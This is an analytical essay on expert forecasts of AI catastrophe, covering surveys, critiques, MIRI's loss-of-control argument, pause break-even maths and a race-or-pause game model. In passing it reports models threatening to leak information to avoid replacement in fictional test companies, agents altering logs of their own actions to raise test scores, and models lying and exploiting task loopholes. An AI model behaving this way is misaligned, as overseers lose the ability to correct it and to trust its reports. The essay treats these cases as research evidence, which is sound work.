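In late 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey went to about 20,000 people, and 15% responded. The 1,321 people asked how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on how the question was worded, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

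Worried people may be more willing to answer such a survey. A slightly reworded version of the question drew a mean of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event, probably in part because those people had chosen to come. Selection could also lower the estimates, because people who go into AI research tend to be optimistic about it, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. Grace and her colleagues did not mention risk in their invitation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of such advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. The result therefore probably wasn't produced by campaigners, but many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the question.

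The researchers' forecasts of progress were also inconsistent. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance of every occupation being automatable only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. The first estimate also depended on how the survey framed the question. Researchers asked when the chance would reach a given level expected it to reach 50% in 17 years, while those asked for the chance by a given year gave answers that implied 34 years.

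*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports less alarm. In mid-2024 the team asked researchers who had published AI papers to name the one thing that worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. Of all respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 usable answers came from about 4% of the people invited. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because someone can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry more about criminals using AI.

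The newest detailed figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median answer depended on how fast AI progressed up to 2030:

| Progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
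|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least one event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. They therefore thought it more likely than not that regulators would have demonstrated harm to consider by then, though it might come too late to prevent something worse.

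MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports much higher numbers. Its 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. These areas include inequality and environmental harm, so "catastrophic" here covers much more than mass death. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only five areas stayed above 10% with practical safeguards, and that AI systems pursuing unintended goals was not one of them.

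### Individual estimates

In autumn 2026, several people who work on AI gave figures much higher than the survey medians. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own estimate of at least 10% "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

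*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Such estimates often cover different outcomes or assume different conditions, so an average of them would mean very little. Some are about extinction, others include any permanent loss of human control, and Williams's applies only if nobody intervenes.

People disagree even when they consider the same event. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 forecasters and experts who estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The concerned group estimated 20%, and the sceptics estimated 0.12%.

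### Numbers without data

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that these probabilities have no basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from its orbit, but extinction by AI has no past cases and no theory from which to calculate its probability. Forecasters also can't test their predictions of it and improve, so nobody can learn which of them are good at it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and gives his claim undeserved authority.

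AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are rough but argues that every policy relies on a guess about the future. A government that lets development continue acts as if the risk is below the break-even probability, even if nobody has written down a number.

The 10% figure is not a measurement, but the lack of data doesn't make it safer to proceed. If the probability is unknown, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof, and the objection to the forecasts doesn't settle that. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, which favours incident reporting over a ban.

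Forecasters who worry about AI catastrophe have some track record on easier questions. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the participants saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The participants' median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate. This is a reason to take their views on the pace of progress seriously, but it is little evidence of whether they are right about the harm.

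### The argument for loss of control

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain why they expect superintelligence to escape control. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours a worldwide halt. Their argument, with a step that they leave partly implicit, has six premises:

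| Premise | Can researchers test it on today's systems? |
|---|---|
| 1. Companies will build AI that greatly exceeds people at all mental tasks | Partly, by tracking progress |
| 2. Such AI will pursue goals over long periods | Yes |
| 3. Current training cannot reliably give AI the goals its developers intend | Yes, for existing models |
| 4. AI with the wrong goals will try to stop people from interfering | Partly, in simulations and incidents |
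| 5. A superintelligent system would succeed | Only some of the skills it would need |
| 6. The loss of control would be permanent and probably lead to extinction | No |

The first three premises have considerable support. Mowshowitz reports that METR's November study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. Agents already pursue goals for days at a time. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie despite developers' efforts to stop them.

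The evidence on the fourth premise is weaker. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites models that threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid replacement, but only in fictional companies. At OpenAI, real agents tried to alter the logs of their own actions to get a better test score. This shows that an ordinary goal can lead a model to interfere with oversight, but not that models would resist shutdown.

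As for the fifth, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguished an AI's ability to undermine human control from its tendency to use that ability. It judged that existing models lacked the ability, and found no expert consensus on how likely a loss of control was. That judgement is more than a year old. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". By November he thought AI might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

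The main weakness is the inference from failures in today's models to failures in a superintelligence. Developers may fix these failures as they learn more, and a more capable model may understand better what people want. MIRI replies that the hardest problems will appear only when models are so capable that people can't recover from a failure. If so, caution makes sense, but good behaviour by current models could never count for much against the theory, so their failures give it little support either.

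### Predictions the theory could fail

The theory that CFCs destroy ozone could be tested early, and balloon measurements confirmed one of its predictions years before anyone measured serious ozone loss. The mirror-life argument has passed fewer tests, but much of it follows from well-understood chemistry, and Kate Adamala found it persuasive enough to stop working towards a mirror cell. Some of the people building AI are also persuaded that it could cause a catastrophe, but many of them have kept building it. Competition may explain this better than doubt, since they would give up far more by stopping than Adamala did.

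To earn similar confidence, AI theorists would need predictions that a rival explanation doesn't share. The obvious rival is that models misbehave because of careless incentives in training, and will stop when developers fix them. The loss-of-control theory should instead predict that:

- after developers train away one kind of cheating, models still cheat in situations that look different;
- with the same amount of safety training, more capable models take more unauthorized actions or hide them better;
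- models resist shutdown even when it wouldn't affect their assigned task;
- methods that control weaker models stop working at a level of capability that the theorists named in advance.

The last prediction would be the most valuable because it gives a number that could be wrong. Results on the first are mixed so far, since only some of Anthropic's training methods improved behaviour in new situations. If outside testers confirmed all four predictions across several companies, premises 3 and 4 would be much stronger. If the predictions failed for several generations of more capable models, the loss-of-control case for a ban would be much weaker. Neither result would settle whether a superintelligent system could defeat every attempt to stop it.

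### The break-even probability for a pause

A pause is worth its cost when the probability of catastrophe is above B/(eL), where B is the benefit given up, L is the loss from a catastrophe and e is the share of the risk that the pause removes. Consider a ten-year pause on models more capable than today's, with these inputs:

- **Loss (L).** The Forecasting Research Institute's catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of the world's eight billion people. At $9 million a life, that is $7,200 trillion. This stretches a figure meant for small risks, but gives a common scale.
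- **Lost benefits (B).** Nobody knows these, so the table tries $10 trillion and $100 trillion. At the same value per life, the higher figure equals about 11 million lives, or roughly a million for each year that the pause delays better medicine.
- **Share of risk removed (e).** The pause has to hold everywhere, and researchers have to use the time to make later systems safe. If the chances are 90% and 55%, e is about 50%.

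| Who stops | Benefits given up | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $10 trillion | 50% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | $100 trillion | 50% | 2.8% |
| Some developers continue | $10 trillion | 5% | 2.8% |
| Some developers continue | $100 trillion | 5% | 28% |
| Most developers continue | $100 trillion | 1% | Above 100% |

The expert panel's median forecast for 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. A 2% risk would justify only the pause in the first row, while 10% would justify the measures in the first three rows.

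The answer depends most on e, the share of risk removed. A tenfold change in B or e moves the threshold by the same factor, but e can also fall to zero. It could even be negative, if the countries that stopped were more careful than those that carried on. Counting extinction as the loss would make L ten times as large and each threshold a tenth as high, but it wouldn't justify a pause that removed no risk.

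Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even an agreement between the United States and China would probably last only a couple of years without worldwide enforcement, because another developer would catch up. They want governments to track AI chips, inspect how people use them, and forbid any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations. These measures would raise e, but also B, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the limit allows.

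Enforcing a halt has its own dangers. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour a halt but rate the risk of harmful lock-in, such as a lasting global authoritarian regime, as medium. A one-in-a-thousand chance that enforcement causes a disaster as large as the one it is meant to prevent would add about $7 trillion to B.

### When would a state choose to pause?

Whether others would stop depends partly on what they think is in their interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium can serve a state's interest if losing control would be harmful enough. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states score −C. The winner has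 a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused.

Suppose the rivals are equal and the winner takes all (W = 1). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected score is 0.5. If one breaks the agreement and races, its chance of winning rises to 82% under one of the paper's main settings. Its expected score is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is below 0.5 when C exceeds about 1.6, so neither state gains by breaking a joint pause. But a state would keep pausing while its rival raced only if C exceeded about 8.9. Between those values, a joint pause and a race are both stable, and the result depends on whether each side trusts the other.

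The word "pause" is misleading here, because a state that pauses still builds superintelligence, only more slowly and with perfect safety, and can still win. The model therefore leaves out the benefits lost by not building it at all. If nobody could build it during the pause, and each state valued this outcome no more than losing, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A government that seriously feared extinction might still put C far above that.

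The 15% risk matters more. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys such as the one by Grace and colleagues, so it shares their weaknesses. If a government thought the risk was only 1%, the threshold under the paper's formula would be about 3.8, because the formula assumes that a state that cuts fewer corners also gains less speed. If that government were also confident that its engineers could be both fast and careful, it would expect the same 82% chance of winning, and C would have to exceed 38 before it preferred to keep the agreement.

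The model also has only two players, who each move once, and treats each state as a single decision-maker. The paper says that more players would probably make a pause harder to sustain. It also argues that governments' fear of losing control is rising, and points to the AI summits and safety institutes they have set up since 2023. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

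More recent events give their case limited support. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown, but President Trump resists one because he fears China would gain an advantage. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his administration's position as "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". China has called the companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In the model, such distrust can keep both sides racing even when both would prefer a joint pause.

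### How much have experts agreed?

The level of expert agreement behind past restrictions has varied widely. Only four or five of about 150 scientists at Asilomar voted against the final statement. The National Academies panel on human cloning was unanimous about safety, and almost everyone in the small field of mirror cells agreed not to build a mirror bacterium. But flu researchers were deeply divided when the United States paused funding for gain-of-function work in 2014, and experts still disagreed about the 2026 ban. The American ban on asbestos did not survive, despite agreement that asbestos kills.

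AI researchers are closer to the flu researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is substantial support, but it combines people who want a ban with people who want a somewhat slower pace. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, but broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks deserved higher priority. Employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but they asked only for the tools to slow down, not for a slowdown.

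Sceptical forecasters put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.12% and concerned forecasters put it at 20%, a difference of a factor of about 170. Fouchier and his critics differed by a factor of up to 40 million on the risk of flu research. However, the flu researchers could trace their disagreement to seven assumptions and check some of them against accident records, while AI researchers have no past takeovers to check their assumptions against.
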